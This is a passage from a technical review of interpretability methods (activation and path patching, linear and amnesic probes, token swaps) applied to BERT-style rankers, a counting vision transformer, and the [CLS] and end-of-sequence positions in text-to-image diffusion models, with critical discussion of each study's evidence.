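If the effect moves to [CLS] because the model takes its score from there, the effect should not move there in a model that averages over all positions. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff studied both kinds of model. Three of their five bi-encoders use [CLS], including TAS-B, and the other two average. Their documents had versions with different gendered words, such as "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women" and the same title with "Men". The rankers often scored these versions differently.

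They report detailed results for one model of each kind, both built on DistilBERT, the same small architecture as TAS-B. In the model that uses [CLS], the effect of the gendered words declined in the later layers while that of [CLS] rose. In the averaging model, the gendered words kept a roughly constant effect through the layers, and nothing suggested that their information moved to [CLS]. The two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, it is good evidence that [CLS] holds this information because of how these models produce their scores, rather than because BERT-like networks generally collect information there.

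The gendered words had an effect even at the start of layer 0. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff conclude from this that the bias originates in the input embeddings. But the documents differ only in those words, so any difference in score has to start with them, whatever the embeddings contain.

In the model that uses [CLS], swapping the output of an attention step at [CLS] had an effect, but swapping the residual stream before that step did not. If the gender information had reached [CLS] before the last layer, the residual stream at the start of that layer would have contained it. The gender signal therefore seems to reach [CLS] only in the last layer's attention step, later than the term-frequency signal does in TAS-B. Different parts of the decision may reach [CLS] at different layers.

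### Which heads bring the signal to [CLS]

Information can reach [CLS] only through attention heads, so Chen and colleagues also swapped the outputs of individual heads in TAS-B. Four heads stood out, one in each of the first four layers: 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching all four together recovered more than the whole gap. Overwriting them with zeros or average values lowered the score considerably. The heads helped only with documents that were among the most relevant to the query, and had almost no effect on the least relevant.

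van Marken and Petcu found three of the four after correcting the filler, and the effect of these three turned negative when the added term came first in the document. Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, a software toolkit for such experiments, ran a demonstration on 1,000 texts without selecting the queries that responded most. No single head in their bi-encoder had a strong effect. The four heads may therefore matter mainly for the kind of document pair that Chen and colleagues selected.

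None of the four heads is in layer 4 or 5, where the effect moves to [CLS]. Chen and colleagues suggest that several weaker heads in layer 4 may do the transfer together, and recommend path patching to investigate further.

An ordinary swap measures a component's total effect through every route. Suppose swapping the output of a head in layer 8 raises a ranker's score by 3 points. The head may have a direct effect, by writing something at [CLS] that stays in the residual stream until the end. It may also have an indirect effect, by writing something at a word's position that a head in layer 10 then carries to [CLS]. Path patching can separate the two. If the swap raises the score by 1 point when it acts only through the direct route, most of the effect depends on later components.

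Activation patching is more accurately described as combining direct and indirect effects in one number, although *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) presents it as measuring only indirect effects.

Lu and colleagues applied path patching to a 12-layer version of MiniLM, a small model of the BERT type. It is a cross-encoder, which means that it processes the query and the document together as one sequence and computes a single logit from the final [CLS] vector. Path patching requires four runs for each sender, the component to swap, and each receiver, the later component that may respond to it:

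1. Run the model on the original document and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the document with the added term and save those vectors too.
3. Run it on the original document with the sender's output taken from the second run. Hold everything else at its original value except the receiver, and save what the receiver now computes.
4. Run it on the original document once more, insert the receiver's new value, and measure the change in the logit.

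The search works backwards, starting with the logit as the receiver. It finds the heads that affect the logit directly, then makes those heads the receivers in the next round.

In the first round, four heads (10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10) each raised the score by more than 30%, all of them in layer 10, the second-to-last layer. The same four stood out when the added word was merely similar to a query term, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec". Across all heads, the effects in the two experiments correlated at 0.9996. The architecture guarantees that these heads act through [CLS], but not that so few heads account for most of the effect or that they are in such a late layer.

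Lu and colleagues examined attention maps only after that. In three of the four heads, [CLS] attended more to a query word the rarer it was in the document collection, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88. The fourth head, 10.10, attended mainly to common words. Lu and colleagues propose that the heads add up how well the document matches each query word, giving rare words more weight. BM25, a standard ranking formula that long predates transformers, does roughly the same.

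Attention maps are better evidence here than they were for BERT's separator token, because path patching has shown that these heads' outputs at [CLS] affect the score, so the heads are not performing a no-op. The maps still do not show what information [CLS] gets from the query words, so Lu and colleagues traced the signal further back. Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 compare query words with document words. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then spread the information about the rarest query words across the whole query. By the time [CLS] attends to a query word in layer 10, that word's vector contains the result of the comparison.

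Two further tests support this account. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the model's table of word embeddings that tracks how rare a word is. When they changed one query word's value along that direction to make it count as rarer, documents that repeated the word generally scored higher. This is causal evidence that the model uses rarity, but it does not show that the model does so through the four heads' attention weights. They also fitted a linear formula to the matching strengths and rarity values. On held-out data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25.

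In this cross-encoder, the signal from an added query term remains at word positions through most of the network. Lu and colleagues patched attention heads but never swapped the whole [CLS] vector, so the study does not establish how completely the signal has moved to [CLS] after layer 10.

Using path patching, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff found that the gender signal in TAS-B also passes through late heads: 5.3 and 5.11 in the last layer and, more weakly, three heads in layer 4. Replacing the output of such heads with its average reduced the score differences between the versions. It did not help with the pairs that differed most, in which the gender-neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". Chen and colleagues infer that the same heads carry information about matching terms.

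These may be the heads that the 2024 study was missing. Different document pairs and a different threshold for reporting heads are more likely reasons that they appeared only now than path patching alone. No heads come after the last layer, so for a head in that layer, an ordinary swap and a path patch to the final residual stream are equivalent.

### Swapping intermediate results in BERT

A ranking experiment of this kind tracks one component of a score. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a more ambitious test of whether BERT solves a logical task by the same steps as a known algorithm. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The sentences follow a strict template. For example, "Every silly professor sells not every book" and "Every silly professor sells not every chair" are neutral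 towards each other. The fine-tuned model takes its answer from [CLS] and is right on 88.5% of test examples, in a split the researchers designed to be hard.

The algorithm works out how corresponding phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines the results. One step compares the objects, here "book" and "chair", which are unrelated. If an experimenter replaces the result of that step with the one from a pair in which both objects are "bread", the algorithm treats the objects as identical and its answer changes from neutral to entailment. If BERT stores the same intermediate result in some vector, swapping that vector between the two runs should change BERT's answer in the same way. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is a stricter test than checking whether a swap closes part of a gap, because the algorithm determines a specific answer that BERT should give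 after each swap.

For each step of the algorithm, they tested the vectors at the relevant words, at [CLS] and at the separators. They did this in all 12 layers except the last, where only [CLS] can affect the output. They sampled 1,000 examples that the model answers correctly and swapped vectors between all one million ordered pairs. For each location, they then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

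The best result was for the comparison of objects, where the set at one location contained 383 of the 1,000 examples. That location was in the fourth layer, at the adjective describing the first sentence's object, not at [CLS]. The best set for a simpler network without a transformer contained only seven examples. Versions of the algorithm that combined slightly different groups of words fitted less well, though the best of them reached 372 examples. Probes, however, could decode the relation between the objects at nearly every location.

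The set of 383 leaves out most of the examples and is the best result from dozens of locations, which makes it less impressive. Geiger and colleagues also required only that each set include at least one pair for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer, so many of the successes could be swaps that were supposed to change nothing. The comparison network was far less accurate, at 46%, and might have failed the test for that reason alone.

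Even so, the result suggests that [CLS] does not carry the decision through the whole network. In the fourth layer, replacing a vector at an adjective's position can change BERT's answer in a way that a logical algorithm predicts, so after that layer [CLS] must still take in information that matters to the answer.

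## Probes and swaps compared in one image classifier

Probes and swaps can give conflicting results about where a network holds its answer, as they did in Geiger and colleagues' study of BERT. A later study compared the two methods at [CLS] in an image classifier that counts objects. By the middle layers, a probe can predict the count from [CLS] with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping [CLS] there does not change the model's answer. The model may still use the count at that stage, since neither method rules this out.

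### What a probe's score depends on

To train a probe, experimenters run a trained model on labelled inputs and save the vector at one position and layer for each input. They then fit the probe to predict the label from the vector, keeping the model's weights fixed, and score it on held-out inputs. They train a separate probe for each layer. Most probes are linear and compute $\text{softmax}(Wx + b)$, much as an output head does. But $W$ is fitted to the experimenters' labels, and the model's later layers may compute nothing like $Wx$. A high score therefore shows only that the label can be recovered from the vector.

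Even that conclusion needs care, because a probe can learn a task largely by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model built on a BiLSTM. Such a probe might recognize each word and memorize its usual tag. To measure this, they created a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this task only by memorizing them.

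A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its near-perfect result on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse the result. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes words easier to recognize.

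Control tasks assume that the model's vectors contain no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its own probe looked unselective on a control task, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The control also has to match the shortcut that a probe could exploit. A probe on [CLS] can't use word identity, because [CLS] is the same token in every input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to vectors from chains of reasoning, where the shortcut is a vector's position in the chain, by giving all vectors at the same position the same random label.

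### Information that a model holds but does not need

A model may also hold information that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense on other sentences. Probing accuracy was 82.8% for one BiLSTM encoder, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

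Much of this came from the ready-made word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the scores fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, and the two kinds of training again gave similar results. They also gave a network the artificial task of judging whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Its accuracy fell when they made the network's vectors smaller, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network retain irrelevant information. None of these networks was a transformer.

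A counting model needs the count to produce its answer, so irrelevance to the task cannot explain why the count is decodable somewhere in the model. But the count may be decodable at positions or in layers where the model never uses it.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing the property and checking what the model then does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe to predict the property, delete from every vector the directions that the probe relies on, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If one such direction were $(1, 0)$, deleting it would turn the vector $(3, 5)$ into $(0, 5)$. The model then continues from the altered vectors. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

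They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word at each position, with that word visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
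| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing random directions did far less damage. Phrase starts were also easy to decode, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing almost any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not significantly predict the damage, though a comparison of only six properties could detect only a very strong relationship.

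Newer studies find similar gaps. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. A probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Preventing the closing position from attending to the matching open bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, scored 100% at all 32 layers, while the causal effect centred on layer 5.

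Probes may still find some of what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) splits a truthfulness probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

### A vision transformer that counts

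Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and swaps on one ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They fine-tuned a version pretrained on ImageNet to count from 1 to 10. Their images contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill a row of three, so every patch is either completely black or empty. They used 100 images for each count, 75% for training and the rest for testing. The model reached 100% accuracy on both sets.

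The main example paired an image of one square and one rectangle with a copy without the rectangle. The model answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. The researchers then made six kinds of swap at each layer and recorded the logit difference between "2" and "1".

| Vectors copied | From | Into | Layers where the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle's patches | two-object run | one-object run | early |
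| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | one-object run | two-object run | early |
| Square's patch | two-object run | one-object run | middle |
| Square's patch | one-object run | two-object run | middle |
| [CLS] | two-object run | one-object run | final |
| [CLS] | one-object run | two-object run | final |

As with the text rankers, the results before the first layer were certain in advance, but the square's effect in the middle layers is a real finding. Both images contain the same square, so by then its vector must contain information about the rest of the image.

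The information it took in seems imprecise. In one test, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's vectors from an image of a rectangle and three squares into a run on an image of the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0) and returned to 1 at layers 9 to 11. Copying one of the squares as well gave 3 at layers 6 and 7, but copying the rectangle and two squares never gave 4. These answers may be compromises between conflicting evidence from the two images. In the main example, where the counts are 1 and 2, a compromise only slightly closer to the count for the image the vectors came from would look like a complete flip. Huang and Chang tried 20 pairs in all and report that the pattern is general, but they don't give a breakdown.

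They also trained linear probes to read the count from one randomly chosen object patch, one background patch and [CLS] in each image. All three scored low in the early layers. In the middle layers, the score for [CLS] rose sharply to over 90%, while object patches improved gradually and passed 90% only in the final layers. The count therefore becomes decodable at [CLS] before a swap there can change the answer. The order is reversed at the object patches, where swaps change the answer before a probe can read the count accurately and stop doing so by the time it can.

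Object patches necessarily lose their influence after the last layer. But the rectangle in the four-object test lost its influence at layer 9, when [CLS] could still have attended to the rectangle in at least two more layers, so the architecture does not explain that part of the mismatch.

The patches of such a model may not usually end up holding the answer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained probes on single patches in a ViT-B/32 that had a classification token. The probes identified ImageNet classes poorly, even in the highest layers. But they were trained on ten images per class and had to distinguish 1,000 classes, which is much harder than distinguishing ten counts.

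### Why a swap in the middle layers can fail

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention may still be writing new signals from the patches into [CLS]. The residual stream makes this easy to picture. If $c_\ell$ is the [CLS] vector after layer $\ell$, its final value in a 12-layer model is

$$c_{12} = c_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_{12}$$

where each $u$ is what one later layer adds. A swap after layer $\ell$ replaces $c_\ell$, but the later layers compute their additions mostly from the patches, which still belong to the original image.

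Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference between "2" and "1" is +6 for the two-object image and −6 for the one-object image. After layer 6, [CLS] already accounts for 2 of the 6 units in each run, and the later layers add the other 4 from the patches. Copying [CLS] at that point from the two-object run into the one-object run then gives 2 − 4 = −2. The model still answers "1", even though it is using the count at [CLS] and the swap has closed a third of the 12-unit gap. Huang and Chang recorded logit differences, but their argument relies on whether the answer flips, and that test would miss an effect of this size.

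The later layers might also overwrite the swapped count completely, for example by subtracting what is at [CLS] and inserting a fresh estimate. Or they might never read the directions that the probe found. Under all three possibilities, the answer would not flip. A swap after layer 6 also cannot detect earlier uses of the count, such as passing it from [CLS] to the patches. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that a failed patch does not prove a variable irrelevant.

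Huang and Chang tried the middle-layer swap in both directions. Copying [CLS] from the two-object run did not change the answer to 2, so [CLS] at that stage is not enough to determine the count. Copying [CLS] from the one-object run did not change the answer to 1, so the patches were enough to preserve the count despite the wrong [CLS]. The answer therefore follows the patches whenever they conflict with [CLS] at that stage. This contradicts the claim that [CLS] carries the decision from the middle layers onwards, though [CLS] may still contribute to it.

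Other experiments make it plausible that later layers undo an intervention. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained new probes on the layers above. After removal from any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had made the information readable again, perhaps from traces that a linear probe could not detect. Some of the information could also have come from [CLS] and [SEP], which Elazar and colleagues left unaltered.

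The evidence from image models is less direct. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the vector already at each position with the size of what the next layer adds. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the additions at [CLS] were relatively small in the first half of the network and much larger in the second half. Swapping the [CLS] vector at a middle layer therefore replaces it just before the layers that change it most.

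Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that how much the last layer changes the [CLS] vector depends on model size. In the small, base and large versions of DINOv2, the vector changed direction abruptly at the last layer. In the giant version, it turned gradually and was already close to its final direction one layer before the end. Swapping [CLS] just before the last layer would probably transfer much more of the output in the giant model than in the others, though Lappe and Giese did not test this.

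### How far the counting result reaches

The artificial images suit swaps better than probes. An object that fills whole patches can be moved intact from one run to another. But Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, point out that on simple synthetic images a linear probe can count with over 99% accuracy before a vision-language model has processed the input. The low early scores at [CLS] show that the count is not available there from the start. However, more objects usually cover more of the image, so a probe could partly estimate the count from the black area. Testing the probe on images with equal black area but different counts, such as one rectangle and three squares, would show how much it relies on area.

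The training set is also small, with about 750 images for vectors of 768 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on its training images, so only its score on the 250 test images is informative. A test score of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and guessing would score 10%, so the high score for [CLS] is reliable.

The low middle-layer scores for object patches are less certain, because more data might raise them. An image of the usual size gives this model 49 patches, so a probe trained on randomly chosen object patches gets only about 15 examples per location, while [CLS] is always in the same place. A shortage of examples could partly explain why these patches influence the answer but are hard to decode. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to estimate from a pilot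 study how many examples a comparison between probes needs. A fixed number can't be relied on, because the requirement varies between concepts. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), probes for two concepts came near their best performance with 80 examples, while a probe for another needed several hundred.

All of Huang and Chang's results also come from one checkpoint, the saved weights from a single training run. A model from another run might collect the count at [CLS] earlier or later. Sharma and colleagues found differences between runs when they trained the same small transformer four times to match verbs with their subjects, changing only the random seed. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of the models, but not in the fourth.

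### What a joint swap would add

Swapping [CLS] together with some, but not all, of the patches could show whether the middle-layer count at [CLS] contributes to the answer. If every vector were swapped, the rest of the network would receive the same input as in the other run and give that run's answer, whether or not the count contributes.

In the invented example, suppose that the patches where the objects stand supply 3 of the 4 units that come from patches, and the background supplies the remaining 1. Copying from the two-object run into the one-object run then gives these results:

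| Swapped after layer 6 | From [CLS] | From object patches | From background | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| [CLS] | +2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Object patches | −2 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | +2 | +3 | −1 | +4 |

Adding [CLS] to the swap of object patches moves the difference from 0 to +4 and changes a tie into a clear "2". If the later layers erased the count at [CLS] or didn't use it, the last two rows would be the same. In a real network the contributions may not add up so neatly, since what [CLS] collects from the patches depends partly on its own vector, but the comparison would still be informative. Huang and Chang's four-object image would be a good test case, because copying the rectangle and two squares never produced the answer 4. If copying [CLS] as well produced that answer, the change would be due to the count at [CLS].

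In vision-language models, the effect of a swap depends on which token positions are copied. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked models about objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They then copied in vectors from a run on a normal yellow banana, at a layer chosen for each model. Copying only the last token, where the model produces its answer, changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0–1% of cases. Copying every token did so in 60–84%, but this is less informative because a complete swap has to reproduce the other run's answer. Copying only the image tokens had most or all of that effect in all nine models tested, while copying only the text tokens had almost none.

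Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that swaps at the last token do not affect vision-language models, but this may hold only for the layers they chose. Che and colleagues swapped tokens at every layer of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots. Swapping all the image tokens reliably changed the answer before layer 15. From that layer on, the effect dropped sharply, while the effect of swapping the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. *Getting to the Point* (2026) likewise found that swapping image tokens during counting stops having an effect in the final layers.

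## Swapping and overwriting end-of-sequence positions

Text-to-image generators are convenient for testing what an EOS vector contains because anyone can inspect the resulting picture. In a generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and a second network generates the image from them. The encoder comes from CLIP and reads from left to right. CLIP itself uses only the EOS vector as its output, but the image network uses every vector, so we can't predict from the architecture alone what an EOS swap will do.

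The image network starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, often 50. At each step it uses information from the prompt through cross-attention, with queries computed from image positions and keys and values computed from the text vectors.

### Exchanging EOS between two prompts

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the EOS vectors between pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left the word vectors unchanged. They report 1,000 pairs in the introduction but 3,000 in the fuller description of the experiment. Of the 3,000, 2,000 follow a template, as in "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and 1,000 are more complex.

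They scored each picture against both prompts in three ways. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt. BLIP-VQA is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" to questions such as "a bird?" and "a blue bird?". The third score comes from MiniGPT-4, which describes the picture and then rates how well it matches the prompt. They also repeated the exchange with only the keys (which help set the attention weights) or only the values computed from the other prompt's EOS.

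| Exchanged at EOS | CLIPScore, prompt supplying words | CLIPScore, prompt supplying EOS | BLIP-VQA, words | BLIP-VQA, EOS | MiniGPT-4, words | MiniGPT-4, EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.236 | 0.276 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.647 | 0.721 |
| Values only | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.372 | 0.398 | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| Keys only | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.713 | 0.238 | 0.803 | 0.622 |

After the full exchange, the pictures matched the prompt that supplied EOS better than the one that supplied the words, on all three scores. CLIPScore is slightly biased here because it compares the picture with CLIP's own EOS vector for the prompt, but the other two scores show the same result. Yi and colleagues conclude that EOS dominates the prompt's influence.

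"Dominates" seems too strong for these numbers. When only the keys were exchanged, the pictures still followed the words, and the other prompt scored 0.238 on BLIP-VQA, roughly what a prompt scores on a picture it barely influenced. Unaltered prompts scored 0.900 in a separate experiment. The prompt that supplied EOS scored 0.444, which is much closer to 0.238 than to 0.900, and the prompt that supplied the words scored only 0.333. Most of the pictures apparently matched neither prompt well.

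The example pictures suggest why. The object usually came from EOS, but the words could still supply a colour or texture, so the words of "a brown chair" with the EOS of "a blue bird" gave a bird with some brown in it. For such a picture, the answer to both "a blue bird?" and "a chair?" is no. Based on attention maps, Yi and colleagues propose that EOS fixes the overall shape early and the words then attend to regions of that shape. A word like "leather" can apply to almost any shape, unlike "chair".

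The effect of the exchange depended mainly on the values. When only the keys were exchanged, the pictures remained faithful to the words. Exchanging only the values gave the prompt that supplied EOS a small lead of 0.026 on BLIP-VQA, compared with 0.111 for the full exchange, so the keys do add something once the values have changed.

When Yi and colleagues used the foreign EOS for only the first few steps and then restored the original, they still got most of the effect. In another test they removed the whole prompt partway through. Images generated with the prompt present for only about the first 20 of 50 steps were nearly identical to the normal ones, with an image similarity of 0.971. The similarity was 0.838 with about 10 steps and 0.539 with none. An experimenter who swapped EOS only in the second half of the steps would therefore have found almost no effect and might have wrongly concluded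 that EOS doesn't affect the image.

### One token in seventy-three places

Stable Diffusion's encoder always produces 77 vectors. The first belongs to a start token, the next few to the words, and the rest to EOS tokens. If each word of "a blue bird" is one token, the prompt has three word vectors and 73 EOS vectors. The exchange replaced all 73 EOS vectors and kept the three word vectors. It is therefore a poor test of whether *one* position holds the meaning of the prompt, since the EOS vectors could have more effect just because there are more of them.

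Yi and colleagues suspected this and varied the number of EOS slots by repeating the words, as in "a yellow cat a yellow cat". As the words took up more slots, the pictures moved back towards the prompt that supplied the words. They attribute part of the EOS effect to EOS slots outnumbering word slots, and also infer that the first few EOS slots carry more information than later ones. But repeating the words changes two things at once, because each added word vector replaces an EOS vector. Exchanging one EOS slot at a time, with the prompt unchanged, would have separated the effect of the number of EOS slots from the effect of their content.

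The same imbalance affects a second experiment, in which they overwrote either the words or EOS with zeros or random noise.

| Words | EOS | CLIPScore | BLIP-VQA | MiniGPT-4 | Similarity to normal picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.311 | 0.900 | 0.741 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | Intact | 0.300 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.889 |
| Noise | Intact | 0.301 | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.879 |
| Intact | Zeros | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.676 | 0.673 |
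| Intact | Noise | 0.215 | 0.361 | 0.543 | 0.604 |

EOS without the words clearly gives better pictures than the words without EOS. This is good evidence that the EOS slots together contain most of what the generator needs, but weaker evidence that the words contain little. Zeros and noise remove the same information from EOS, yet BLIP-VQA falls to 0.539 with zeros and 0.361 with noise. At least part of the damage from noise must come from the noise itself, which fills about 70 slots when the prompt is short. Zeros can also disturb the network, so even 0.539 may understate what the words could do. Overwriting the words changed only a handful of slots, and the choice of replacement made little difference.

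### The start token takes the attention

Cross-attention in Stable Diffusion also shows that a token can receive most of the attention without carrying any information about the prompt. Yi and colleagues averaged the weights over the image and found that the start token received more than 0.9 of the attention throughout denoising. Because this token comes first in a left-to-right encoder, its vector is the same for every prompt.

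If the start token has weight 0.9 at some position in the image, the output of cross-attention there is

$$0.9\,v_{\text{start}} + 0.1\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the value vectors from the words and EOS. The first term never varies with the prompt. Everything the prompt contributes at that point arrives through the remaining tenth of the weight. This also helps explain why exchanging the EOS keys did so little, since new keys mostly redistributed a small remainder.

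Yi and colleagues filled all 77 slots with the start vector, and the pictures showed nothing of the prompt. The prompt's content reappeared when they kept one start vector and filled the other 76 slots with EOS vectors from the prompt. The start token may still be necessary to absorb surplus attention, as attention sinks do in language models.

### When the words outweigh EOS

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, reached a different view of the words using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated pictures from 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", covering 17 animals, and stopped the image network from attending to chosen text vectors. The text encoder had already run, so the remaining vectors still contained any information they had taken from the hidden ones. The researchers then looked for the animals in the pictures with an object detector that agreed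 with human labels 81% of the time.

| Hidden from the image network | Only first animal | Only second animal | Both, separately | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.00% | 20.00% | 12.25% | 1.50% |
| All the words | 33.25% | 42.00% | 3.00% | 4.00% |
| First animal's words | 3.00% | 82.00% | 2.75% | 3.25% |
| Second animal's words | 89.00% | 1.75% | 0.50% | 4.50% |

(The remaining pictures contained a mixture of the two animals.)

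With all the words hidden, 96% of the pictures still showed at least one of the animals or a mixture. The special tokens evidently contain both names, which agrees with Yi and colleagues. But when one animal's word remained visible, the pictures nearly always showed only that animal, so a single word vector could outweigh roughly 70 EOS and padding vectors that still contained the other name.

These results are compatible because the two experiments create different conflicts. In the exchange, EOS contains information about a bird but not a chair, so the word "chair" conflicts with it. In the two-animal test, EOS contains information about both a cat and a dog, so the word "cat" only has to favor one of the animals already there. Each group of vectors can produce a recognizable animal on its own, and which group determines the image depends on what the other contains.

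In *The Curious Case of End Token*, Yesiltepe, Dalva and Yanardag (2024) also swapped EOS, in this case to edit pictures, and found a similar but milder effect. When they kept the words of a prompt for cars but substituted the EOS of "sea", the cars stayed and the background became a seascape, so EOS did not decide the main object here. The effect may be milder because their formula treats EOS as a single vector with an adjustable strength, which is a smaller intervention than replacing every slot. The evidence consists of example pictures and ratings by 25 people, who scored the quality of the edits at 3.20 out of 5, against 3.58 for the best of three existing methods. The ratings show that the swap is a usable editing tool, but the study did not compare EOS with other positions.

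### Padding and words in other generators

Whether the padding positions affect the image depends on how the developers trained the generator. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) studied six generators. They encoded a prompt, then replaced either its word vectors or its padding vectors with "clean" ones from a prompt made entirely of padding. The clean vectors contain nothing from the original prompt, but they are less disruptive than zeros or noise because the encoder really produces them. The team generated 5,000 images per condition, ten for each of 500 prompts.

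The generators with frozen text encoders, including Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and FLUX, did not need the padding. Pictures made without its content were almost indistinguishable from normal ones, with a distance of 0.01 or 0.02 between the two sets. Pictures made from the padding alone had distances between 14.5 and 31.1. The result was reversed in a generator whose developers had adapted the language model LLaMA as its encoder, where the distance was 0.48 for the padding alone and 7.37 for the words alone. Training had apparently moved content into the padding, mostly into the positions closest to the words.

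This seems to contradict the swap in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the unused slots had so much influence. But Yi and colleagues count every unused slot as EOS, while Toker and colleagues treat CLIP's EOS as distinct from ordinary padding. Both results could be right if the first EOS holds most of the content and the later slots add little. The generators also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

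FLUX does use its padding, but during image generation, so an intervention at the text encoder's output alone would have missed it. Its image network updates the text vectors as it runs, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 leaves them fixed. Toker and colleagues therefore repeated the replacement before every attention block at every step. Pictures made from the padding alone had a CLIPScore of 0.22 against the prompt, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the normal picture. They often had the right mood or some of the right objects but did not capture the prompt's main idea. The picture for "Two dogs writing poetry", for instance, kept several visual features but not the poetry. The padding seems to serve as spare storage, like register tokens in vision transformers.

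The most direct test of a single EOS vector is in *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025). They kept one text vector at a time, replaced all the others with clean padding, and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still matched. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 62% of pictures made from EOS alone matched the whole prompt, compared with 73% of those made from the full set of vectors. So one vector can carry most of the prompt information this generator uses, and the effect of EOS does not depend only on the number of EOS vectors.

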